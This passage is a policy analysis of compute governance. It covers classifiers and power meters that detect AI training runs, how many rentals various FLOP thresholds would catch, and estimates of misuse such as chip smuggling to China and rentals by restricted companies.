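For the June study, Rahman and Tajdari ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop graphics chip to the B200 data-centre chip. The jobs included 867 training runs and 352 in which a finished model answered questions, classified images or did similar work. The other 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and recordings of idle chips.

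The researchers took nine readings from each chip every second, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy it was. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the job down or expose the customer's data. They divided the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as how regularly the power rose and fell. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify each window as training or not.

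Training leaves a recognisable trace partly because it takes about three times as much computation as running the model on the same text. The model first processes the text much as it would for a user. The chips then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the first step. These two steps repeat in a cycle.

On runs it was not trained on, the classifier had a sensitivity of 98.9%, a false-positive rate of 3.06% and a precision of 97.4%. When trained on eight of the chip models, it also classified at least 99% of ordinary work correctly on the ninth. But a version trained on only one laptop or desktop chip often misclassified more than half of the examples from data-centre chips. A provider would therefore need training examples from hardware reasonably like its own.

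Simpler tests produce many more false alarms. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, chosen because they might be hard to tell from training. For 101 of them (35%), the amount of arithmetic performed per byte of data moved to or from memory fell within the range for training. The classifier can do better because it follows how the readings change over time.

### When training is rarer

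The 97.4% precision applies only to a test in which training was very common. About 62% of the runs were training, and the reported error rates imply that about 54% of the windows were. The two shares differ because runs varied in length. The next table uses the precision formula to show how precision would fall if training were rarer and the sensitivity and false-positive rate stayed the same.

| Share of windows that show training | Precision | Wrong flags for every 100 right ones |
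|---|---|---|
| About 54%, as in the test | 97.4% | 3 |
| 10% | 78% | 28 |
| 1% | 25% | 306 |
| 0.1% | 3% | About 3,100 |

A provider can partly choose which row applies to it by choosing which customers to screen. Large training runs are bound to be very rare among customers who rent a single chip for an afternoon, but they may be common enough among those who rent thousands of chips on a fast network for most flags to be right. It makes sense to first use billing records to exclude customers who could not have reached the threshold, then run the classifier only on the rest.

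The classifier gives each window a probability, so the provider can also move the cut-off. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for hidden training to accept more false alarms than a provider that wants to keep its customers.

The table counts 30-second windows rather than customers, and a 90-day rental contains 259,200 such windows. If the 3.06% error rate applied evenly, a customer who never trained a model would still produce about 7,900 flagged windows. More likely, some kinds of work look like training most of the time and others almost never do. A provider would need a rule for when to report a customer, such as when more than half of their windows in a week are flagged. The error rate of that rule could be far above or below 3.06%, depending on how the errors cluster.

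### Power from a single chip

A chip's built-in readings reach the provider through software. Unlike an ordinary cloud customer, a company that owns its chips controls that software and could send a government false readings. A sensor outside the chip avoids this problem.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, which the chip either ran or trained in one of three ways, and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even when it had not learned from any recordings of the language model being tested.

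The clearest sign was a brief dip in power draw when the chip updated the model's weights, probably because the chip spends most of that time moving data. The dip lasts long enough that the classifier did almost as well with only one in every 256 readings.

The accuracy figure alone is not enough to calculate the classifier's precision when training is rarer. It corresponds to about 28 mistakes in 930 recordings, 420 of which contained no training. The false-positive rate would be about 7% if all 28 mistakes were recordings without training that the classifier labelled as training, and zero if none were. If 1% of recordings contained training, precision could therefore be as low as 13% or as high as 100%.

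Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update, but a random five-second sample of a real run might not, especially if the developer processes a lot of data between updates.

The built-in readings are easier to use for a provider that controls its own machines. The clamp would be more helpful to a government that doesn't trust the provider. However, the government would need physical access to the hardware, and it would need 4,000 clamps to watch each of the chemistry company's chips.

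### A meter for the whole site

A power meter for a whole data centre would be much simpler to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) used simulated power records to test whether training could be detected this way. When many chips train one model, they draw high power while calculating and less while exchanging results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and because the chips keep in step, it should show up in the power draw of the entire site.

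The rhythm is not perfectly steady, because an overheating chip or a congested network can slow the whole run, sometimes for hours. Methods that look for a fixed frequency therefore fail. The better of the two tested caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% of those whose rhythm drifted moderately.

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. The method splits five minutes of power readings into short overlapping frames and measures the strength of each frequency in every frame. It then looks for a strong signal whose frequency changes only gradually from one frame to the next. In simulations, it detected every training run whose frequency drifted little or moderately and 96% of those that drifted most. The researchers set the detection cut-off so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large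 training run would raise a false alarm.

The equipment can be modest, as the meter only has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. But in the simulation, one job accounted for 90% of the site's AI power, with eight smaller training jobs in the background. Power use at a cloud data centre with hundreds of customers may look quite different, and a meter at the entrance could not show which customer was responsible for a training run.

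### Three false alarms a day

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window means about three false alarms per site per day. An agency monitoring 100 sites with no large training runs would receive about 290 false alarms a day.

The number of alarms in a day is much more informative than any single alarm. An honest site would set off about three alarms a day, while a training run that the detector catches 96% of the time would set off about 276.

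Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows as they arrive, so the system doesn't have to wait until the end of the day to raise an alarm. They compare each new window with 5,000 simulated windows that contain no large training run, and keep a running score that starts at 1. A window that looks more like training than all 5,000 multiplies the score by about 35, and one that ranks outside the top quarter reduces it. The system raises an alarm when the score passes 1,000, so two very suspicious windows in a row are enough, while the effect of an occasional window that wrongly looks like training soon fades.

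The test gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, or 0.15% of days. At that rate, the agency with 100 sites would face about one false alarm a week if it restarted the test every day.

Pooling works this well only if false alarms at the same site are mostly unrelated. If a single cause produces them all day, the score rises as it would during real training.

### Ordinary work that looks like training

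Several ordinary kinds of work might cause such persistent errors. One is bulk processing with a finished model, such as running it on a large set of test questions overnight. The chips repeat the same steps together and may produce a rhythm similar to that of training. Servers that only process users' prompts, while other machines generate the answers, may also produce this rhythm. Prompt processing also accounted for many of the set-ups in Rahman and Tajdari's difficult cases, and its ratio of arithmetic to data movement can almost exactly match that of training.

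Some rhythms come from the equipment. Kimpson and colleagues measured a slow oscillation on a real A100, which came from the chip's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. They expect it to matter less at a large site, because thousands of chips would not oscillate in step.

The researchers also simulated five jobs that were not training but had a similar rhythm, including a finished model receiving requests in regular bursts and a non-AI program that repeated the same calculation. Three different classifiers each labelled all five as training in at least 97% of recordings, although the researchers had set the cut-offs to give a 1% false-positive rate on the ordinary AI service. A customer with an unusual but innocent workload could therefore face a false-positive rate close to 100%.

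A provider could reduce these errors by setting the cut-off from its own records and listing the known recurring patterns at each site. It could also ask the customer about the activity before filing a report. If the customer says it is running an overnight batch of test questions, the provider can check whether the timing fits.

### Small tests and simulations

The evidence comes from far smaller systems than a reporting rule would cover. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings total about 117 chip-hours, which the chemistry company's 4,000 chips would use in less than two minutes. None of the recorded jobs ran on more than eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as recognisable, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but have not tested this. Gargiulo and Kulp used a single chip, so their results may not apply to other devices.

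The choice of non-training work to test may affect the false-positive rate even more. Rahman and Tajdari left out data processing, predictive analytics and services that answer many users at once, all of which are common in real data centres. They also tested only Nvidia chips, although Google and Amazon rent out chips they designed.

The site-meter results depend on how realistic the simulation is. Its model of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of ordinary AI services themselves and have not checked it against real power records. Power records for whole sites are mostly confidential, but cloud providers have them and could find out fairly easily how often the method would raise a false alarm on their customers.

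In all three studies, detection became less accurate when the operator deliberately disguised training as other work.

### Training and misuse

The detectors recognise training, not misuse, and would flag the chemistry company whatever its model was for.

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all large rentals involve training and that one in 1,000 involves misuse, always through training. A perfect training detector would flag only the half that involve training. One in 500 flagged rentals would then involve misuse, compared with one in 1,000 of all large rentals. The other 499 would also involve training, but by honest customers.

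The detectors would help more with undeclared training runs, because providers could use them to catch a customer who trains a model after promising only to run finished ones. But a customer who rents chips to run a finished model for cyberattacks is not training anything, so even a perfect detector would not flag the rental.

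## How many purchases would each compute threshold catch?

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover very few finished models but a lot of rented compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and put only two of them above 10^26. Estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that by the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to perform 10^26 FLOP about every 40 hours, nearly all of them rented.

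### From FLOP to dollars

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours, which cost $140 million at an illustrative $2 an hour.

Both the chips and the prices have changed. Nvidia's newer B200 has a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median advertised prices without a long-term commitment for November 2026 as $3.92 an hour for an H100 and $7.99 for a B200. The table assumes both chips run at 40% of their top speed.

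| Total FLOP | H100 chip-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3.92 an hour | B200 chip-hours | Cost at $7.99 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 32 | $140,000 | $270,000 | 31,000 | $250,000 |
| 10^24 | 700,000 | 320 | $1.4 million | $2.7 million | 310,000 | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3,200 | $14 million | $27 million | 3.1 million | $25 million |
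| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,000 | $140 million | $270 million | 31 million | $250 million |

The B200 does more than twice as much work per hour as the H100 but costs about twice as much, so switching to it cuts the cost by only about a tenth. Customers who commit in advance usually pay less. At Sarı's median reserved price of $3.26 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $230 million. The largest buyers negotiate prices that no public index includes.

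The 40% is also approximate. The larger model in *Thomson* took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and about 88,000 B200 chip-hours, which works out to 65% of top speed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for the main stage of training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At 20%, every cost in the table would double.

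### Models above each line

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers. Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, partly because many developers don't publish enough information to calculate their training compute. It estimated some of the missing figures from the models' test scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

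Many more models exceed the lower thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Interpolating smoothly between that count and the 33 models above 10^25 would give roughly 100 above 10^24.

In April 2025, Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed the two higher thresholds. Their median forecasts were:

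| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| End of 2026 | 77 | 24 |

The forecast for 10^25 looks plausible so far. GPT-4, the first model on Epoch AI's list, came out in March 2023. At the average pace since then, the count would have reached about 40 by the end of 2025, so reaching 45 required only a modest acceleration. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. Kumar and Manning's medians imply 32 new models during 2026.

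The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Only three models have public estimates above that threshold: Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, which are on the list, and the later Grok 4. Other recent models may well exceed it without their developers saying so.

The US Commerce Department estimated that its September 2024 proposal would at first cover no more than 15 companies. A company can release several models a year and make many more purchases, so 15 companies could generate far more than 15 reports.

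### Why purchases outnumber models

Developers use most of the compute they buy for work other than the final training of models they release. Denain and Wu estimate that these final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. For the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6% over roughly the following year. The rest of the spending paid for experiments, computer-generated training data and models the companies never released.

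These companies therefore spent between four and ten times as much on research and development compute as on final runs. Egan and Heim estimated two to four times, but they counted operations rather than dollars. Chips tend to sit idle more often during research, so the ratio in FLOP is probably lower than the ratio in dollars. But a provider that converts billed hours into FLOP would count the idle hours too.

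MiniMax rents all its research compute, and spent $141 million on it in the year to September 2025. At $2 an hour, that buys about 70 million chip-hours, or 10^26 FLOP at 40% of top speed. On the same assumptions, the final training runs for all the models it released in 2025 add up to about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A rule that counted a year's purchases could catch MiniMax at a threshold of 10^26, although none of those models came close to it.

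Developers also need compute to run finished models for their users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between running models for users and R&D, according to Epoch AI. If final training runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, they used only about 5% of the total.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. At 40% of top speed, those chips would perform 10^26 FLOP about 220 times a year. Requiring a report for each contract might produce a handful of reports about OpenAI, while requiring one for every additional 10^26 FLOP would produce about 220 a year.

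Companies outside the leading AI labs also use a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the labs at Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to systems that recommend videos or products. Rented chips can also run scientific simulations, which a count of AI models would not include.

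However, a rule on rentals would miss some of the largest training runs, because Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) has its own data centres. According to Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known training run as of September 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### An upper limit on the number of reports

No public source gives the number of large compute purchases, but the world's supply of chips sets an upper limit. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, AI chips equivalent to about 12 million H100s were in service at the end of 2025. Running all year at 40% of top speed, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP. If customers bought all of it in amounts just large enough to trigger a report, the number of purchases in a year would be:

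| Threshold | Maximum number of purchases |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,500 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 15,000 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 150,000 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1.5 million |

The real numbers would be much lower, because companies use many of these chips themselves and the biggest customers buy many times the threshold in one contract. Even the 1.5 million is only about 7% of the 21.5 million currency reports that American businesses filed in fiscal 2025. An agency could probably read every report at 10^26 FLOP, but not at 10^23.

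### Do buyers cluster far from the line?

Egan and Heim predict a "bimodal distribution", in which most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more, because training a leading model costs so much more than other AI work and few companies attempt it. If so, a provider could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold without bothering many customers who would never cross it.

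Finished models don't fall into two separate groups at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI gives a numerical estimate for 25 of its 33 models, and nine of those estimates are between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of the 22 uncertain models are probably just below the threshold. Epoch AI's data since 2010 show a few very large training runs and many smaller ones.

The gap was a little clearer at 10^26, at least in mid-2025. The nearest estimate below that threshold was 6.4 × 10^25, for GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so one of the few large models could have been on either side of the threshold.

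Egan and Heim's prediction was about customers, though, and total purchases may be distributed differently from models. OpenAI and Anthropic were each using the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, which puts them far above either threshold. MiniMax and Z.ai were much closer. At $2 an hour and 40% of top speed, MiniMax's research spending over a year bought about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and Z.ai's bought about 1.6 × 10^26. If the provider assumed 20% of top speed instead, both would fall below 10^26.

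Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but cloud providers could test the prediction with their own billing records. If many customers are this close to the threshold, the rule would have to specify how to estimate FLOP. Otherwise, two providers could treat identical purchases differently.

### What happens if the line stays fixed

If every training run became ten times larger, a fixed threshold would catch as many runs as a threshold ten times lower catches today. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months. If runs of all sizes had kept growing at that rate, the number of models above 10^26 would have risen from two in mid-2025 to about 33 by the end of 2026.

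More detailed forecasts gave similar results. Kumar and Manning's median forecast was 24 models by the end of 2026, while Epoch AI's 2025 projection was about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. For 2030, Epoch AI projected 235, with a range of 61 to 528. It counted only models notable for reasons such as their performance or influence, and fewer than half of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP met that standard. Its projections therefore probably miss more models as the largest runs move further above the threshold.

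Known training runs have not kept up with the fivefold trend. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and by September 2026 the trend implied a run more than six times as large. Developers may have trained such models without disclosing their size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also suggests that the large AI companies have put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods. This would slow growth in the number of very large models, but not in the compute that companies buy.

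Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the B200 price in the first table, $10 billion would buy 10^26 FLOP about 40 times over. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's total AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, and the upper limit on the number of reports rises at the same rate.

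Until 2026, falling prices also let more customers afford enough compute to reach the threshold. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the average price of an H100 falling from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. This cut the cost of 10^25 FLOP on H100s from about $46 million to about $20 million.

Rental prices have since risen, with increases in 2026 of 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200, according to data cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The number of customers above a fixed FLOP threshold can still grow if their budgets rise faster than prices.

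A threshold in dollars would catch smaller rentals as prices rose. At $2 per H100-hour, a $14 million threshold would catch rentals of about 10^25 FLOP or more. At $3.92, it would catch rentals of about half that size or more, even if no customer bought more compute.

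## What share of compute reports would reveal misuse?

No compute reporting scheme appears to have published data on what its reports led to. The US Commerce Department never put its January 2024 cloud proposal into effect, and its remote-access rule has applied only since November 19, 2026. Any estimate therefore has to start from the base rate, the share of large purchases that involve misuse.

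The share of compute reports that would reveal misuse depends heavily on the kind of misuse. Smuggled chips probably make up a few percent of the world's supply. Chinese companies also rent a lot of compute, but estimates of how much vary by a factor of 13. There is no publicly known case of a large training run meant to cause serious harm.

### Smuggled chips as a share of sales

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the range is about 1% to 7%. The central share would be 5.5% using a lower Epoch AI estimate of world capacity, 12 million H100s.

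Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two methods. The first adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which total about 282,000 H100s. It then adjusts down for false allegations and up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells. The two methods gave estimates of 530,000 and 700,000, respectively.

This agreement is less reassuring because many of the figures on sellers come from an earlier estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. A third estimate of 452,000, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, also builds on the CNAS work.

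Sales figures offer a rough check. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chips worth US1 billion entered China despite US curbs* describes a Financial Times finding that smugglers moved at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips to China in three months of 2025. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in roughly the same quarter was $41 billion, according to Fortune (2025), so the smuggled chips equalled 2.4% of that revenue. If smugglers charge 1.5 to 2 times the original price, as Epoch AI thinks possible, the share at original prices falls to between 1.2% and 1.6%.

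All these figures are shares of chips or money, whereas a reporting scheme counts purchases. The share of purchases that involve smuggling could be well below 3% if a few enormous orders supply most of the smuggled chips, or above 3% if smugglers place many small orders while honest companies place huge ones.

### Prosecutions and the Senate hearing

Court records show what a report on a smuggler's purchase might have contained. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions. In a Tampa case, the listed buyer was a property company that prosecutors say had never completed a property deal.

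The largest case involves people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that these people had a company in Southeast Asia order $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). A Taiwanese broker pleaded guilty on November 12, 2026, while a co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty. Super Micro is not a defendant.

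In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles over exports worth more than $300 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026), the indictment alleges that the owner told manufacturers the servers were for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those two countries didn't need a licence at the time, and the paperwork looked valid when the servers left. A threshold report on such a sale would have covered a case of misuse but would not have shown that it was one.

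Calculating a base rate from five prosecutions would require knowing how many similar orders were honest, and no public source gives that number.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell machines containing them to data centres or cloud companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as blaming "our customers' customers' customer".

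Nvidia has little reason to exaggerate smuggling, so its admission is good evidence that the base rate is above zero, but it is little help in estimating how far above. The admission also suggests that reports on Nvidia's own sales would mostly name honest computer makers, and that the misuse happens two or three sales later.

Senators also asked about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but had stopped selling to it after being unable to carry out some inspections. The Justice Department is still investigating.

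### Rentals by restricted companies

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could usually rent one. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two large rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia to train models for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, also Blackwell chips. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

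These are large enough to exceed a compute threshold. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so Tencent's chips equal about 34,000 H100s. At 40% of top speed, they would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 12 weeks. If INF Tech's chips were also B200s, they would pass 10^25 FLOP in about eight weeks but take a year and a half to reach 10^26.

The total is much less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 to 9 million H100s. The upper figure assumes they rent all the compute that is commercially available. King thinks the lower figure, which is based on press reports and is about 7% of the upper one, is closer to the truth. As far as King knows, cloud providers don't share their own figures with the public or the US government.

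In May 2026, Tan called these rentals "perfectly legal". Both involve far more than the roughly 750 H100s at which the November rule starts to require a licence. A customer who had broken no rule in October could therefore be part of a violation by the following spring without having changed anything.

The 7% is not a violation rate, because some data centres will get licences, others will drop their Chinese customers, and some uses are exempt. It is also unclear which existing services need a licence, because the rule applies to those that provide a "significant volume" of compute but does not define that phrase, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

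It is now unclear whether some past deals were legal. Commerce says an older rule already required a licence for chips if a Chinese company would remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Commerce has advised companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The number of violations in 2025 therefore depends partly on how one interprets a rule written before that year.

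### Harmful and undeclared training runs

No large training run for a harmful purpose is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none exists. A government that discovered one might keep it secret, and a provider's billing records would not show what the model was for.

There is little evidence on undeclared training runs, because few laws have required developers to declare them and outsiders often cannot tell how much compute an undeclared model took to train.

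### Why known cases understate the rate

Smugglers take steps to pass inspections. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. The indictment also describes a recording from that December of the Taiwanese broker and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the day before Commerce inspectors were due.

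Cases also take years to become public. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. In December 2026, it was still unclear whether Megaspeed had smuggled anything. A count of cases from the past two years will therefore miss some that investigators have already opened.

Public records cover only a small part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched about six months of Chinese government records and found 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly, and considers its totals almost certainly too low.

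Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. The true total could therefore be 1.25 to 10 times the amount detected. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so these rates are educated guesses that draw on estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Epoch AI's list may also overstate how much computing power was diverted to China. Courts have not tested most of the allegations, and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China. Megaspeed alone accounts for about 39% of the computing power on the list, and Epoch AI allows that it may have diverted nothing.

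### Why one reseller's rate doesn't apply to everyone

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves 37% unaccounted for. In a separate Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers, or 57%, went to China.

Investigators looked at these buyers because something already seemed wrong. If 37% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 had gone to China, smugglers would have moved 7.4 million, more than four times the top of Epoch AI's range.

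Regional figures have the same problem. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but smugglers route chips through Malaysia because so many legitimate chips go there. Base rates also differ between regions and between types of buyer, so a Malaysian figure doesn't apply to a buyer in Ohio or Norway, or to a Malaysian hospital.

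Old rates can also be misleading. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling in 2025 is three times its estimate for 2024, partly because the United States briefly stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to be legal in China. A rate for chip sales can't be used for rentals either, because smugglers want to take the hardware away, and renters never have physical access to it.

### How little a clean record proves

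Suppose an agency investigates 60 randomly chosen buyers and finds no misuse. If the true rate of misuse were b, the chance of 60 clean results would be (1 − b)^60. That chance is 5% when b is just under 5%, so at 95% confidence, the agency can say only that the rate is below about 5%.

If no misuse is found among n buyers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misuse rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 buyers with no misuse, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000, but the world's chips could supply at most about 1,500 purchases of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

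Even if somebody had investigated the purchases behind all 33 models that Epoch AI lists as trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found no misuse, the misuse rate for similar future models could still be as high as 9%.

The formula also assumes that investigators find every case of misuse. If they miss half of the cases, 60 clean results are consistent with a misuse rate of up to 10%. Super Micro's count of 2,107 servers would have been recorded as a clean result.

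### A thousand reports

The next table shows what an agency might find among 1,000 purchases above a threshold, at three base rates of misuse. The base rates are invented, and so is the filter, which flags 90% of purchases that involve misuse and 3% of those that don't.

| Base rate | Cases of misuse | Share of all reports | True flags | False flags | Share of flagged reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
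| 1 in 20 | 50 | 5% | 45 | 28.5 | 61% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 30 | 13% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 0.45 | 30 | 1.5% |

Without a filter, the share of reports that concern misuse is the base rate. The share that reveal misuse would be lower unless investigators recognised every case. With the filter, the agency has 74 reports to investigate in the top row and about 30 in the bottom row.

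The filter flags about 30 honest buyers whatever the base rate. An agency that received 34 flags one year and 30 the next would have to investigate the flagged buyers to learn whether misuse had become rarer.

For chip exports, Epoch AI's figure of 3% falls between the top two rows. If it also applied to purchases, about 30 of the 1,000 reports would concern misuse, as would nearly half of the flagged ones. Rentals by restricted companies could be as common as in the top row, at least until data centres have adjusted to the new rule. For models built to cause harm, there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the top row or the bottom row is closer to the truth.

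The 90% sensitivity is probably too high. Nobody has measured how well any filter detects compute misuse, and the 3% false-positive rate resembles the error rate of a classifier that detects training, which is usually innocent. If front companies hid misuse well enough that the filter caught only 30% of cases, the share in the middle row would fall from 13% to about 5%.

### Twenty reports

A threshold could also be so high that only 20 buyers exceed it in a year. The long-run percentages would be the same, but the percentages in most years would be far from that average.

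| Base rate | Expected cases a year | Chance of a year with no cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1 | 36% |
| 1 in 200 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If 1 in 200 reports concerned misuse, the agency would see a case about once a decade. The annual share would be 0% in most years and 5% in a year with one case, so neither figure would be much use for judging the scheme. The filter would flag an honest buyer about three times every five years.

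Waiting for more data would be of limited help, because the same few AI companies would probably exceed the threshold every year. Ten years of reports on them would not amount to 200 independent buyers.

### Does misuse become rarer as purchases get smaller?

Lowering a threshold adds reports, but it reduces the share that involve misuse only if misuse is less common among the added purchases than among those above the old threshold. Suppose 1 of the 20 purchases above a high threshold involves misuse, or 5%, and a lower threshold adds 980 more purchases. If 4 of the added purchases involve misuse, the overall share falls to 0.5%. If 49 do, it stays at 5%, and if 98 do, it rises to 9.9%.

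The known smuggling cases vary widely in size. The next table groups the 12 allegations on Epoch AI's list of diverted chips by total computing power. The dividing lines, 3,200 and 32,000 H100s, correspond to about 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP over 90 days.

| Total computing power | Allegations | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More than 32,000 H100s | 2 | 90% |
| 3,200 to 32,000 H100s | 3 | 7% |
| Fewer than 3,200 H100s | 7 | 3% |

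A threshold of 3,200 H100s would have covered 97% of the computing power, but only if somebody had added up each smuggler's orders. Individual orders can be far smaller. One purchase in the Los Angeles case was 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or around $280,000 each. The average shipment that C4ADS traced was worth about as much as one of those servers. CNAS found 132 Chinese listings for restricted chips. Where sellers gave a figure, the stated stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards.

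The list probably overrepresents large orders, because they attract attention. One broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia. The list also leaves out honest buyers, so it cannot give a base rate for purchases of any size.

The share of reports that reveal misuse may well be highest for mid-sized purchases. Many of the largest buyers are companies such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which would find it hard to pose as somebody else. Little-known cloud companies and resellers are more common among buyers of a few thousand chips, so lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP could raise the share of reports that concern prohibited buyers. A much lower threshold would add universities and ordinary start-ups, and the share would probably fall again. This is a guess, but officials could test it if exporters shared sales data broken down by size.

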